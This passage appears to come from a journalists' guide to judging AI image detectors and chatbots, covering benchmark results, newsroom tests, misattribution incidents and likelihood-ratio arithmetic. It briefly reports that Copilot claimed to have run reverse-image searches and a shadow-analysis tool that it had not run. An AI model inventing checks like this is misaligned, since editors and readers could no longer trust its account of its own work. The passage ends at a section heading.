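All ten detectors scored 5 to 36 percentage points lower on WildAIGC-Bench than their own averages on the older collections. The older tests were easier for several reasons. PE-518 was trained partly on WildRF, which also supplied one of the eight tests, and it scored 99% on that test. Some collections contain shortcuts that can inflate scores, such as the fixed width of Chameleon's photographs. Most importantly, researchers usually get their fakes straight from a generator or from people who openly share AI pictures, because those images are easy to label, and most of them are entirely AI-made.

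WildAIGC-Bench also includes genuine photographs in which only a jacket or a vehicle has been changed, and others that an AI tool has enhanced. These contain little of the evidence that a detector of wholly generated images looks for. Part of the fall in performance therefore probably reflects the benchmark's broader definition of a fake, which is the one newsrooms need.

### Fakes that nearly every system accepts

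For 222 of the 600 fakes, at least three quarters of the 24 systems answered "real". For 96 of them, at least three quarters of each of the three groups gave that answer. These included an invented tower near the Taipei 101 skyscraper and a collage that placed a football official at two matches. Twenty-two systems accepted as real a press photograph of Australian ministers to which somebody had added luxury-brand clothes, and 23 accepted an image in which an AI tool had invented clear faces and clothing from blurry footage.

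The systems' mistakes also overlap far more than chance would produce. If the eight general-purpose models made unrelated errors, multiplying their miss rates gives the share of fakes that all eight would miss, about 0.26%, or one or two of the 600 pictures. All eight missed the same 89. Agreement among three chatbots that a picture is real is therefore much weaker evidence than three independent judgments would be.

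Systems of different types have fewer misses in common. Of the 94 fakes that all ten detectors missed, Gemini caught 45, and B-Free caught 79 of the 240 that Gemini missed. Someone who treated a flag from either tool as a warning would have caught 439 fakes, or 73%. The two tools together would have wrongly flagged at most 30 of the 638 genuine photographs, just under 5%, which is the total if they never flagged the same one.

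That pair looks good partly because both tools rarely flag genuine photographs. Yu and colleagues tried all 80 combinations of a detector and a general-purpose model, and in a typical combination the detection rate and the false-alarm rate both rose by about 9 points. Balanced accuracy improved in only 35 of the 80. Adding a second tool that often raises false alarms can easily make the results worse overall.

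Small edits were the hardest test. Yu and colleagues paired 20 of the edited pictures with their original photographs and counted a system as right only if it flagged the edit and accepted the original. On 17 of the 20 pairs, most systems accepted both pictures. Gemini got the most pairs right, with 8, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 1.

One of the edits, presented as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared, is a photo from which somebody had removed two parked vehicles. None of the 24 systems distinguished it from the original. The edit leaves an ordinary empty space, with no strange shapes or implausible event for a multimodal model to detect.

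Detectors give a slight hint in such cases. B-Free scored the edited picture higher than the original in 13 of the 20 pairs, compared with about 10 expected by chance, but it classified both pictures correctly in only 4 pairs.

### What a caption gives away

Yu and colleagues used 126 fakes that they had cropped out of posts to measure how much the surrounding text and marks had helped the general-purpose models. Cropping lowered these models' detection rate by 13 percentage points on average and raised the detectors' rate by 5. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 62% to 34%.

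In 12 of the posts, the margins held both a sign of AI, such as a generator's visible mark, and text describing the supposed event. Cropping off the margins lowered the general-purpose models' detection rate on these posts by 45 points. In the 35 posts whose margins held neither, cropping raised the rate by 1 point. GPT flagged a picture of a train because of the visible mark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but judged the cropped version to be plausible news footage. It also judged two pictures of celebrating cricketers doubtful when a caption placed them at the 2026 final, but accepted them once the caption was cropped out.

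Such answers may be right, but they add little to what a checker already knows from reading the post. Giving the model the full post and the crop in separate chats can show what its verdict rests on. If it calls the full post fake and the crop real, the caption or a mark probably determined the verdict, and the checker can look into that directly.

Cropping helps detectors by giving the picture more pixels. PE-518 resizes every image to 518×518 pixels, so a picture that fills a third of a screenshot gets only a third of them. The surrounding text and buttons may also interfere with detection. Of the 126 posts, PE-518 flagged 13 as they were, 16 after Yu and colleagues had blurred the surroundings, and 18 after cropping. The differences are small, but cropping takes little effort.

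### Which pictures the test leaves out

WildAIGC-Bench contains only fakes that somebody could trace to evidence of AI use, so it leaves out forgeries that nobody has exposed. Those forgeries have probably fooled people more thoroughly, but they may or may not be harder for software to detect.

A few sources also supplied much of the collection. Lead Stories, Snopes and AFP account for 223 of the 600 fakes, and two broadcasters, Australia's ABC and the American ABC News, account for 378 of the 638 photographs. The false-alarm rates therefore mostly describe professional news pictures and could well be higher for heavily processed phone photos. When Yu and colleagues gave every source page equal weight, Gemini's balanced accuracy fell from 79% to 77%, but it still ranked first.

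A more serious concern is that the multimodal models may have been trained on some of these fakes, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. A fake that has just appeared can't have been in the training data, so their lead may shrink just when a newsroom most needs it.

### What sharing does to the detection rate

The pictures in WildAIGC-Bench had already passed through platforms, so the test can't be used to measure how much platforms add to the difficulty of detection. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*. Their RRDataset starts with 10,000 AI images and 10,000 photographs, many of them news scenes of war, disaster and politics. They sent each picture between two and six times through services such as WhatsApp, Facebook, X and Telegram. They also made copies by scanning or photographing printouts, and by photographing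 screens and projections.

The table shows the share of fakes flagged in each condition by four of Li and colleagues' 17 detectors and by GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. The researchers had trained the detectors, but not GPT-4o, on some of the collection's pictures.

| System | Fakes as generated | After sharing | After scanning or re-photographing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT | 94% | 93% | 64% |
| DIRE | 90% | 90% | 1% |
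| AIDE | 79% | 75% | 76% |
| SAFE | 98% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 79% | 69% |

SAFE was the best of the five on fresh files but useless on shared ones, because it called nearly everything real. That also cut its false-alarm rate from 12% to 1%, so a newsroom that looked only at false alarms would have thought the tool had improved. DIRE, which tests how well a diffusion model can reconstruct a picture, still worked on pictures shared through the platforms but not on those that had been re-photographed or scanned. That is perhaps unsurprising, since a photograph of a screen carries the traces of a real sensor. GPT-4o missed more fakes and raised more false alarms on the re-photographed copies, where it flagged 23% of the genuine pictures, up from 7%.

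People struggle with shared copies too. Li and colleagues asked 192 volunteers to judge pictures without any tools. Those who saw newsworthy scenes recognised 46% of the fakes in their original form and 23% of the shared copies. After looking at a few examples, they recognised 42% of the shared copies.

Pandey found the same effect in Chameleon's web images by looking at their dimensions. Generators usually produce pictures whose sides are multiples of 64 pixels. One of Pandey's trace-based detectors caught 75% of the fakes that still had such dimensions, but only 42% of those with other dimensions, which had almost certainly been resized. SimLBR, which relies more on what a picture shows, caught 87% and 83% respectively. Resizing and saving the fakes again lowered detection rates in that test by another 5 to 11 points. Processing a fake to hide its origin can lower the rate further.

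Training detectors on damaged pictures helps a great deal. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 20 teams submitted detectors. The fakes came from a wide range of generators, some of them very recent, and the organisers damaged half of the test pictures with up to five successive steps, such as blur, noise and compression. They measured how often a detector scored a fake higher than a photograph. Scores on the clean pictures did not predict scores on the damaged ones. The winning team reached 99.7% on the clean pictures and 97.2% on the damaged ones, while the team in ninth place reached 99.5% and 83.4%.

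### Why the published figures differ

Ren and colleagues tested 16 publicly available detectors and got much worse results than those from the competition. Averaged over 12 collections, the best detector was right 75.0% of the time and the worst 37.5%. The table compares the four tests.

| Test | Fakes | Training on similar pictures | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Circulating images, including small edits | None arranged | 79% balanced accuracy |
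| Ren and colleagues | Generated images from 12 collections | None arranged, some overlap | 75% average accuracy |
| Li and colleagues | Generated images, some shared or re-photographed | Yes | 90% accuracy |
| Gushchin and colleagues | Generated images, half of them damaged | Yes | 97% of fakes ranked above photographs, on damaged images |

Training a detector on pictures like those in the test makes the largest visible difference to its results. DRCT, the winner in Li and colleagues' test, reached 90% after training on part of RRDataset. Yu and colleagues ran DRCT on the same collection with its published settings and got 60%. Competitors in the NTIRE challenge also knew roughly what to expect, and the winning team trained on millions of pictures, including some from the newest commercial generators. A newsroom can't prepare a tool this way for next month's forgeries.

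The detector AIDE appears in three of the tests, and a vendor could honestly quote any of its results, which range from nearly perfect to nearly random. A version trained on the GenImage collection scored 99.7% on GenImage's own test pictures and averaged 66% across the 12 collections. On RRDataset, AIDE scored 57% as published and 78% after further training on that dataset. On circulating images, it scored 54%.

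Detector rankings are also unstable. In Ren and colleagues' test, the detector SAFE was right on 99.8% of one collection and 3.2% of another, and some detectors moved by as many as 18 places between collections. Ranking first in one test is therefore a poor reason to buy a tool. The 3.2% score also suggests that the second collection was mostly fakes, and a tool that flagged every image would score very well on such a collection.

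Detectors also tend to do worse on images from newer generators. Ren and colleagues found that average accuracy across all the detectors fell from about 79% on images from generators released in 2020 and 2021 to about 38% on images from those released in 2024. Even a good detector can score lower on a newer version of the same generator. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* gives B-Free a score of 98.5 on Midjourney v5 and 88.5 on v6.1.

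The competition's 97% measures how well a detector ranks pictures, with no threshold, so an editor can't use it to work out how many photographs the tool would wrongly flag. PE-518 had a similar figure, 98.6%, on the older collections before it was tested on circulating images. The competition also used only wholly generated images, and the winning system was not among the 24 in WildAIGC-Bench, although Yu was on the team that built it.

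If a vendor gives a newsroom a single accuracy figure, the newsroom can ask for separate detection and false-alarm rates, measured on images copied from online platforms and made by generators newer than the tool. None of the four tests covers the commercial detection services that many newsrooms use. The best evidence on those services comes from journalists who have tried them.

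## Try the public tools and know how they have performed

Journalists have tested commercial detection websites and chatbots on far fewer pictures than the research teams did, but they used the services the way readers do, often on the free tier. These services are supposed to work on any picture, while a watermark checker looks only for particular companies' marks.

### Five websites and 45 war pictures

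NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, ran one of the most detailed of these tests in spring 2026 (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*). It took 15 genuine pictures connected with the war in Iran, from sources such as Reuters, the Associated Press and Google Earth, and used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to make two altered copies of each. For the light edit, it asked the AI tool to improve the lighting and blur unnecessary parts of the background. For the heavy edit, it asked for a change that altered the picture's meaning, such as adding smoke rising from a nuclear facility or Iranian markings on a plane.

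They uploaded all 45 pictures to five detection websites and counted a score of 50% or more as "AI". The table shows how many of the 15 pictures in each group the tools flagged.

| Tool | Genuine | Lightly edited | Heavily edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The published figures for Hive's heavy edits conflict. Nine of 15 is 60%, but the article gives 73.33%, which would be 11.

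The tools wrongly labelled genuine pictures as AI in 10 of 75 verdicts (13.3%), and six of those ten came from ScamAI. Hive and Sightengine raised no false alarms but did worst on the heavy edits, and Sightengine missed two thirds of them. Overall, the tools were right in 87% of verdicts on genuine pictures, but in only 73% or 76% of verdicts on heavy edits, depending on which Hive figure is correct.

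Fifteen pictures are too few to rank the tools. A tool that wrongly flags one genuine picture in ten would make no mistakes on 15 about a fifth of the time, so the clean records of Hive and Sightengine are weak evidence. ScamAI's actual false-alarm rate on such pictures could be anywhere from about 16% to 68%, and even 16% would be a poor result for a newsroom.

There is no agreement on whether a detector should flag the light edits. ScamAI flagged more of them than of the heavy edits, and its co-founder, Dennis Ng, told NewsGuard that a minor enhancement leaves a trace of AI editing, as a larger change does. That is plausible, since many AI editors rebuild the whole picture. A flag from such a tool can be good evidence that an AI program processed the file without indicating whether the smoke was there.

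### What the companies answered

Ng said that detection tools generally need high resolution to recognise a real image and that ScamAI could adjust its model for particular uses. Rawad Baroud, ZeroGPT's chief executive, blamed resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur, and acknowledged that news images from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. Anatoly Kvitnitsky, chief executive of AI or Not, also mentioned low image quality. Hive did not answer NewsGuard's emails.

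These explanations are plausible, but the pictures they describe are the ones readers are most likely to upload. The errors are also the opposite of those made by SAFE, the research detector that accepted nearly every shared picture as real. Readers therefore can't predict whether a tool will rate a poor copy of a picture as more or less genuine unless they know how that tool behaves.

Sightengine's founder, David Lissmyr, said that its base model looks for fully AI-generated or heavily edited pictures, and that more advanced models can flag lighter edits. This may explain why the base model missed the light edits, but not why it missed ten heavy ones.

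The accuracy figures on the companies' websites don't show how often their tools wrongly flag press photographs from wars. AI or Not advertised 98.9%, which the company had measured itself on an academic collection, and ScamAI advertised 95.3%.

### More than 1,000 scans

A larger test, in The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?*, covered more than a dozen detectors and chatbots in February 2026. Its more than 1,000 scans included video, audio and music as well as photographs.

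Many of the detectors flagged a picture of two people laughing, but ChatGPT, which had made it moments earlier, did not. The detectors had more trouble with an invented view of a seaside port. The reporters suggest that some companies train their tools mostly on faces because their customers use them to catch identity fraud.

As in NewsGuard's test, the tools did better on genuine images than on fakes. Most missed edits to real photographs, including the White House's altered picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong.

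When The New York Times sent the companies its results, many replied that no detector would be right every time. Several said they were about to release major updates, so the results may not apply to later versions of their tools.

### Why the tools disagree

In NewsGuard's test, the five tools disagreed on 35 of the 45 pictures. They made only ten mistakes on the genuine pictures, so they disagreed on at most ten of those and at least 25 of the 30 edited ones. For example, three tools flagged a photograph of an Iranian missile to which an AI tool had added "No Kings", the slogan of protests against Donald Trump, and two accepted it.

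The main reason is that the companies have no shared definition of "AI-generated". According to Hive's customer documentation, *Image and Video Detection*, its main model determines whether a picture is *entirely* AI-generated. A photograph with added smoke is not, so the model may be working as designed when it accepts one. A separate Hive model looks for deepfakes, in which AI has put one person's face onto another's. ScamAI, by contrast, counts any picture that has been through an AI filter as AI-generated. A correct "not AI-generated" result from Hive therefore doesn't mean that nobody altered the picture.

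Hive recommends starting with a threshold of 0.9 for images, whereas NewsGuard used 0.5 for every tool. At 0.9, Hive would have flagged no more of the heavy edits, and possibly fewer. The choice of threshold matters most for middling scores. In October 2023, a 404 Media reporter ran a genuine New York Times photograph from Gaza through a free detector, which rated it 52% likely to be artificial. That score counts as "AI" at NewsGuard's threshold but is well below Hive's.

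The tools also use different evidence. Sightengine analyses only the pixels, so changing a file's metadata does not affect its score. Hive returns its scores along with any signed record of origin it finds, and warns that people can strip or falsify metadata. NewsGuard used each company's free or cheapest model, so someone using a more expensive model from the same company might get a different answer.

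Companies change their tools, sometimes within days of a public mistake. Google updated its watermark checker after Full Fact's investigation of five politicians' pictures. The human-rights organisation WITNESS tested free and low-cost detectors in February 2024. GIJN's *Spotting Deepfakes in an Election Year*, written by WITNESS staff, reports that most of these tools disclosed too little about their training data and last update for a user to interpret the results. Someone who repeats a check next month may find that the software has changed without notice.

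Because the tests differ so much, rankings can easily reverse from one to another. In NewsGuard's test, AI or Not caught every heavy edit and Sightengine caught the fewest. But Sightengine publishes a table, which it credits to a French defence ministry evaluation presented in November 2026, in which it comes first of eight commercial systems with a score of 0.978 and AI or Not comes last with 0.800. Guessing would score 0.5. Sightengine has an obvious interest in publishing that table, but both results can be right, because its scores measure how well a tool ranks fakes above genuine pictures, without a threshold for calling an image fake.

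A second tool can still be useful when it disagrees with the first. The totals in NewsGuard's table allow a rough test of majority voting, in which at least three tools would have had to flag a picture. Only three tools raised any false alarms, and one of them did so just once, so a majority would have wrongly flagged at most one of the 15 genuine pictures. It would have caught at least 11 of the 15 heavy edits, because ScamAI, ZeroGPT and AI or Not missed only four between them. But it would also have flagged at least nine of the 15 light edits, so it couldn't separate a brightened photograph from a falsified one. The test was also small, and on the harder fakes in WildAIGC-Bench many systems made the same mistakes, which voting can't correct.

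### Asking a chatbot

Many people ask a chatbot instead of using a detection site. In November 2025, AFP's *AI's blind spot* described a picture that seemed to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal. People trying to find him asked Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-style search, whether the picture was real, and it said yes. AFP found that a web developer had made the picture with Nano Banana, Google's own image generator. Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot also said that a picture of a torchlit protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir was real, but AFP traced it to Gemini.

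Without separate software, such as a watermark detector, a company's chatbot can't recognise pictures made by the company's own image generator, because it has no record of what the generator has made for other users. The chatbot can only judge whether a picture looks plausible, and developers train generators to make plausible pictures.

Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, showed how much separate detection software can help chatbots recognise AI-made images and videos. They removed the visible marks from five images made with Nano Banana Pro, and Gemini, which can check for Google's invisible watermark, recognised all five. They also removed the visible marks from 20 videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and asked three chatbots two questions about each. Gemini failed to identify the videos as AI-made in 78% of its answers, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Grok in 95%. These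 figures count refusals as failures. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged that ChatGPT can't tell whether AI made a picture or video, but the chatbot disclosed this limit in only 2.5% of the tests.

These reports date from November 2025 and January 2026, and newer models may do better. Any model's written explanation is much less trustworthy than its confident tone suggests.

A detector runs the same calculation on every file, so testers can count its errors at any threshold. A chatbot, by contrast, composes its reply word by word and can describe a check it never ran. In the Tow Center's 2025 test on genuine press photographs, Copilot claimed to have searched for one picture on three reverse-image engines, run a shadow-analysis tool from the investigative group Bellingcat and consulted US copyright records. CJR reports that it made all this up. A chatbot's claim that it searched and found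 no match is not evidence unless it comes with a working link.

Each of the seven chatbots called at least one of the ten photographs AI-generated, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did so for six. Sometimes a chatbot called a downloaded copy AI-generated and a screenshot of the same picture real, or the reverse.

A chatbot's correct answer may also depend on a published fact-check, which a picture that appeared an hour ago won't have. Full Fact asked several chatbots about false claims before it published its checks and again afterwards. Grok and one Gemini model correctly identified some AI images of Earth as fake only the second time. Other errors persisted.

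Chatbots are more useful for finding clues. Most chatbots in the Tow Center's test could read out-of-focus signs in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest, which helped them identify the exact location. But Grok mistook Valencia for Venice in a photograph of floods because someone in it wore a "Venice Beach" T-shirt. A checker can confirm or reject a suggested place using maps and other photographs, without trusting the chatbot's reasoning.

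### When a wrong result spreads

In October 2023, Israel's official Twitter account posted a photograph of what it described as the burnt body of a baby killed by Hamas. A commentator with more than half a million followers then posted a screenshot in which AI or Not labelled it AI-generated. 404 Media got the same result, but four other detectors did not label it AI-generated, and AI or Not did not flag two other pictures from the same Israeli post. Hany Farid found no sign of AI. He pointed to consistent shadows and to the straight edges of a table leg, which generators of the time usually got wrong. He could not tell what the photograph showed, which he thought was a question for a coroner.

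By then the screenshot had spread widely. One post that used it drew more than 21 million views before it came down, according to The New York Times' *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way* (2023). AI or Not changed its finding to "inconclusive" because somebody had compressed the picture and obscured identifying details, and it then refined its detector. Kvitnitsky told the newspaper that the company had considered whether it was causing more confusion and had decided to keep the service running. The tool was badly suited to judge this picture, so "inconclusive" would have been a good answer the first time, instead of a firm verdict.

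In March 2026, rumours spread that Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, had died in the war with Iran. People claimed that he had six fingers in a video of a press briefing, and Grok's output supported this. Netanyahu then posted a video of himself in a café near Jerusalem, holding up both hands. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026), published by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, reports that Grok labelled that video a deepfake too. Others shared a Hive result rating it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. That score is above Hive's recommended threshold, so using the threshold would not have prevented the error.

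NewsGuard thinks that a filter or light edit blurred the background slightly and that the blur set off the detector. Specialists whom BOOM consulted through WITNESS thought the blur probably came from a phone's portrait mode, which needs no later editing. Three teams examined the video with several kinds of software and found no significant evidence of AI manipulation. Some of their tools flagged the area around the coffee cup, which the experts attributed to the strong contrast between the cup and his jacket.

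Not every expert analysis was so clear. The PolitiFact article *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that Farid's company GetReal detected no manipulation in the video, while two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results. Evidence from outside the file was more convincing. The café posted its own pictures of the visit, and the beams and shelves in the video matched those in September 2025 footage of the interior.

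A false claim that a photograph is AI-generated can do harm even when no detection tool is involved. After the strike on the school in Minab, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately labelled it AI-generated, and that later checks confirmed it was authentic. In the meantime, bereaved families faced the claim that their children's graves were fake.

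They also describe Saeed Ismail, a young man from Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Bluesky users decided he was AI-generated because the English embroidered on his blanket was garbled. Cheap textiles often carry misspelled English as decoration, and the lettering was really on the blanket. He spent hours arguing that he was a real person.

### Getting some use out of a public tool

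Before uploading an image, a checker should consider who could be at risk if the service kept it. WITNESS's staff warn that it is often unclear how these sites store and use what people send them. A photograph from a confidential source, or one that shows a protester's face, may be better left off a free website.

For other pictures, as with heat maps, running the tool on undisputed photographs from the same source takes only a few minutes. The reporter at 404 Media did something similar with two more pictures from the same post. If the tool flags none of them, its flag on the disputed picture means more, though it is still only a reason to look further.

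It also helps to check whether a detector gives the same answer after a small change to the image. In 2023, a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly moved the US stock market. WITNESS staff found that a detector flagged the whole picture but did not flag an enlarged crop of its right-hand side. Cropping out the text of a post usually helps a detector, but cropping the picture itself removes evidence. A result that changes when someone trims an edge or saves the file again is too unreliable to publish.

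The checker should save the file along with the score, the date, the name of the tool and model, and the maker's recommended threshold. A colleague can then repeat the test on the same file and see whether an update has changed the result.

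## Turn the results into a probability

To work out the chance that a flagged picture is fake, an editor needs to know both the detector's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of fakes among all pictures of the same kind. A flag on a picture from an anonymous account should worry a newsroom more than the same flag on a picture from its own photographer.

### Odds before and after the test

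The strength of a test result is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the tool gives that result for fakes than for genuine photographs. For a flag, the ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The calculation uses odds, which compare the number of fakes with the number of genuine pictures. If 5% of pictures are fake, there are 5 fakes for every 95 genuine ones, so the odds are 1 to 19. The rule is:

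odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

When Yu and colleagues tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on circulating images, it flagged 60% of the fakes and 1.57% of the photographs, a ratio of about 38. Multiplying odds of 1 to 19 by 38 gives 38 to 19, or 2 to 1, so a picture it flags has about a 67% chance of being fake.

Counting pictures gives the same answer. At a base rate of 5%, 1,000 pictures include 50 fakes and 950 genuine photographs. The table shows the results for these pictures under three sets of rates from the same test.

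| System | Fakes flagged (of 50) | Genuine photographs flagged (of 950) | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a flagged picture is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 | 15 | 38 | 67% |
| Average of the ten detectors | 14 | 110 | 2.4 | 11% |
| FakeVLM | 33 | 471 | 1.3 | under 7% |

FakeVLM catches more fakes than Gemini, but its flag barely changes the odds that a picture is fake. A picture that the average detector flags is still probably genuine.

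Two error rates are easy to confuse. Gemini wrongly flags 1.57% of genuine photographs, yet a third of the pictures it flags are genuine. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024), a study of Twitter profile pictures, calls the second rate the false discovery rate and warns against confusing it with the first. A vendor that advertises "1% false positives" normally means the first. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine pictures. If one picture in a hundred is fake, only about 48% of the pictures it flags are fake.

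A ratio can fall below 1. *VendorBench-100* (2026) tested models on 79 fakes and 21 genuine photographs, and one multimodal model was right 71% of the time. It flagged 71 of the 79 fakes but also all 21 genuine photographs, so a flag from it slightly lowered the probability that a picture was fake.

### When the tool answers "real"

For a "real" verdict, the ratio is the share of fakes that the tool misses divided by the share of photographs that it accepts. Gemini's is 40 / 98.43, or about 0.41. If half of the pictures a source posts are fake, a "real" verdict lowers the chance that one of them is fake only from 50% to about 29%. If 5% are fake, the same verdict lowers the chance to about 2%, which is low mainly because the picture was very likely genuine before the test.

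A score shown as a percentage needs the same treatment. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), which covers AI-text detectors, points out that you can't read a score as a probability without knowing the base rate behind the tool's calibration. If a tool is well calibrated on equal numbers of fakes and photographs, a score of 97% means odds of 97 to 3 that the picture is fake. Since the odds started even, the likelihood ratio is also 97 to 3, or about 32. On a picture desk where 5% of pictures are fake, the same score means a 63% chance that the picture is fake.

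### How far to trust the rates

The rates are estimates, and small tests give imprecise ones. Sightengine raised no false alarms on the 15 genuine war pictures that Blachez and colleagues uploaded, and it caught 5 of the 15 heavy edits. Dividing 33% by zero gives an infinite ratio, which would wrongly imply that a flag is proof. But a tool that wrongly flags 18% of such pictures has about a 5% chance of flagging none of 15, because 0.82¹⁵ is about 0.05. The test is therefore compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 18% (a one-sided 95% bound), which would make Sightengine's ratio less than 2.

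If a detector makes no errors on *n* photographs, the upper limit on its error rate is about 3 / *n*. A company would need to test about 3,000 photographs without a false alarm to support a claim of one false alarm in a thousand.

Larger samples narrow the range but don't remove it. Gemini raised 10 false alarms in 638 photographs, which is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of about 0.75% to 2.9%, so its 67% probability could be anywhere from about 52% to 81%.

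A rate measured on one kind of picture may also be wrong for another, however large the sample. The detector B-Free caught 94% of the fakes in the Synthbuster collection and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the photographs, a ratio of about 314. In the Chameleon collection, it caught 62% and wrongly flagged 8.8%, a ratio of 7. If 5% of the images checked were fake, a flagged image would have a 94% chance of being fake based on the Synthbuster rates and a 27% chance based on the Chameleon rates.

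In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026), Hive caught 84% of 200 AI images and flagged none of 200 photographs. Ali calculates that the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.83%, which would make Hive about 46 times as likely to flag an AI image as a photograph. But the photographs were Flickr uploads from 2004 to early 2014, and Hive's results indicated that its training had covered the generator. A newsroom checking a new phone picture has neither advantage.

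### When two tools agree

The rule also works for a second test, starting from the odds after the first, but only if the two tools make their errors independently. If the same blurred background triggers both tools, the second flag adds little evidence.

Ali measured the effect by running three freely available detectors on 2,000 AI images and 2,000 photographs. One detector flagged 85.0% of the AI images and 16.8% of the photographs, a ratio of about 5. Another flagged 79.1% and 5.5%, a ratio of about 14. Multiplying the two ratios, as if the detectors were independent, gives about 73. When at least two of the three detectors agreed, which nearly always meant this pair, they caught 69.5% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.65% of the photographs, so the real ratio was about 42. Agreement was still much stronger evidence than either flag alone, but the pair's false alarms coincided almost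 twice as often as independent errors would have.

Tools from the same developer are likely to overlap more in what they catch and miss than tools from different developers. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared two AI-text detectors from the same company. The newer one missed 36% of the AI texts that the older one had missed, but only 4% of those the older one had caught. The researchers left the newer tool out of their calculation because including it would "count the same evidence twice".

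*Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combined five scores, three of them from versions of the same detector. Those three versions shared a preparation step, so one fault could remove all three scores. In one test, four of the five scores were missing and the fifth indicated "real", yet the system reported a 99.85% chance that the image was AI-generated. Singh and colleagues recommend withholding a verdict unless at least two different detector designs have produced a score.

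Running one detector on several copies of a picture doesn't produce independent evidence either. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) warns that a detector may give very different scores to different online versions of the same image. A checker who keeps only the highest score, or treats each score as separate evidence, will overstate the evidence.

A unanimous "real" verdict is also weaker evidence when detectors miss the same fakes. In Yu and colleagues' test, all eight general-purpose models accepted the same 14.8% of the fakes, so even if they had also accepted every genuine photograph, the ratio would be 0.148. A picture that started at even odds would therefore still have at least a 13% chance of being fake after all eight called it real.

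### Why an original or a watermark usually counts for more

The false-alarm rate limits how much evidence a flag can provide. Even if Gemini caught every fake, its ratio could not exceed 100 / 1.57, or about 64. Stronger evidence has to come from a feature that genuine pictures almost never have.

A watermark usually meets that test. In Ali's sample, OpenAI's checker found SynthID in only 36 of 200 AI images, mainly because the marks first appeared partway through the week the sample covered. It found none in 200 photographs. If Google's published false-alarm rate of 0.1% also holds for OpenAI's checker, a hit has a ratio of 18% / 0.1%, or 180. That is almost five times Gemini's ratio, although Gemini catches over three times as many fakes. The 200 photographs alone support a ratio of only about 10, so the figure of 180 depends mostly on Google's rate. A missing mark has a ratio of about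 0.82, so it barely changes the probability that an image is AI-generated.

Each ratio applies to only one claim. In March 2026, Al-Monitor (2026) carried an AFP report about a picture of a US pilot facing a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet. The pilot appeared to have four fingers on each hand, and AFP found a SynthID watermark, but the picture was an AI-enhanced image of a real event. The watermark was strong evidence of AI processing but much weaker evidence that the encounter was invented.

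Finding the original image can be even stronger evidence. NewsGuard's *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center* covers a picture of an Iranian missile with an inscription about the victims of "Epstein Island". NewsGuard found a version from before the war without the inscription, and two detectors also indicated AI editing. That earlier version would be very unlikely to exist if the inscription were real, so the base rate barely matters and the detectors add almost nothing.

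### Three pieces of evidence on one picture

Often there is no original and no watermark. Suppose a picture shows a ferry on fire in a busy harbour, and the desk puts the base rate at 5%. Gemini flags it, which gives a ratio of 38. B-Free also flags it, and its rates on circulating images, 36.3% and 3.13%, give a ratio of 11.6. Six hours later, nobody has found another picture of the fire. The editor judges that this would happen one time in five if the fire were real and every time if it were invented, which gives a ratio of 5.

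Multiplying 38 × 11.6 × 5 gives about 2,200. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 19 by that number gives about 116 to 1, or a 99% chance that the picture is fake.

That figure depends on the base rate and the one-in-five estimate, which are judgements, and on the two software ratios, which assume that the ferry picture resembles those in Yu and colleagues' test. The calculation also treats "AI processed this file" and "this fire never happened" as the same claim. If someone had used AI to sharpen a real photograph of the fire, both tools could correctly detect the processing, but the conclusion that the fire never happened would be wrong.

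The calculation also assumes that the two tools err independently. They seem to on the fakes, where both tools flagged 139 of 600, close to the 131 expected by chance. On genuine photographs, the published totals are consistent with anywhere from zero to ten shared false alarms. If B-Free wrongly flagged the same ten photographs as Gemini, the two flags together would have a ratio of only about 15, less than Gemini's flag alone. With the editor's factor of 5, the chance of a fake would then be about 80% instead of 99%, so a range of 80% to 99% is safer for the desk to use than 99% alone.

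### If nobody knows the base rate

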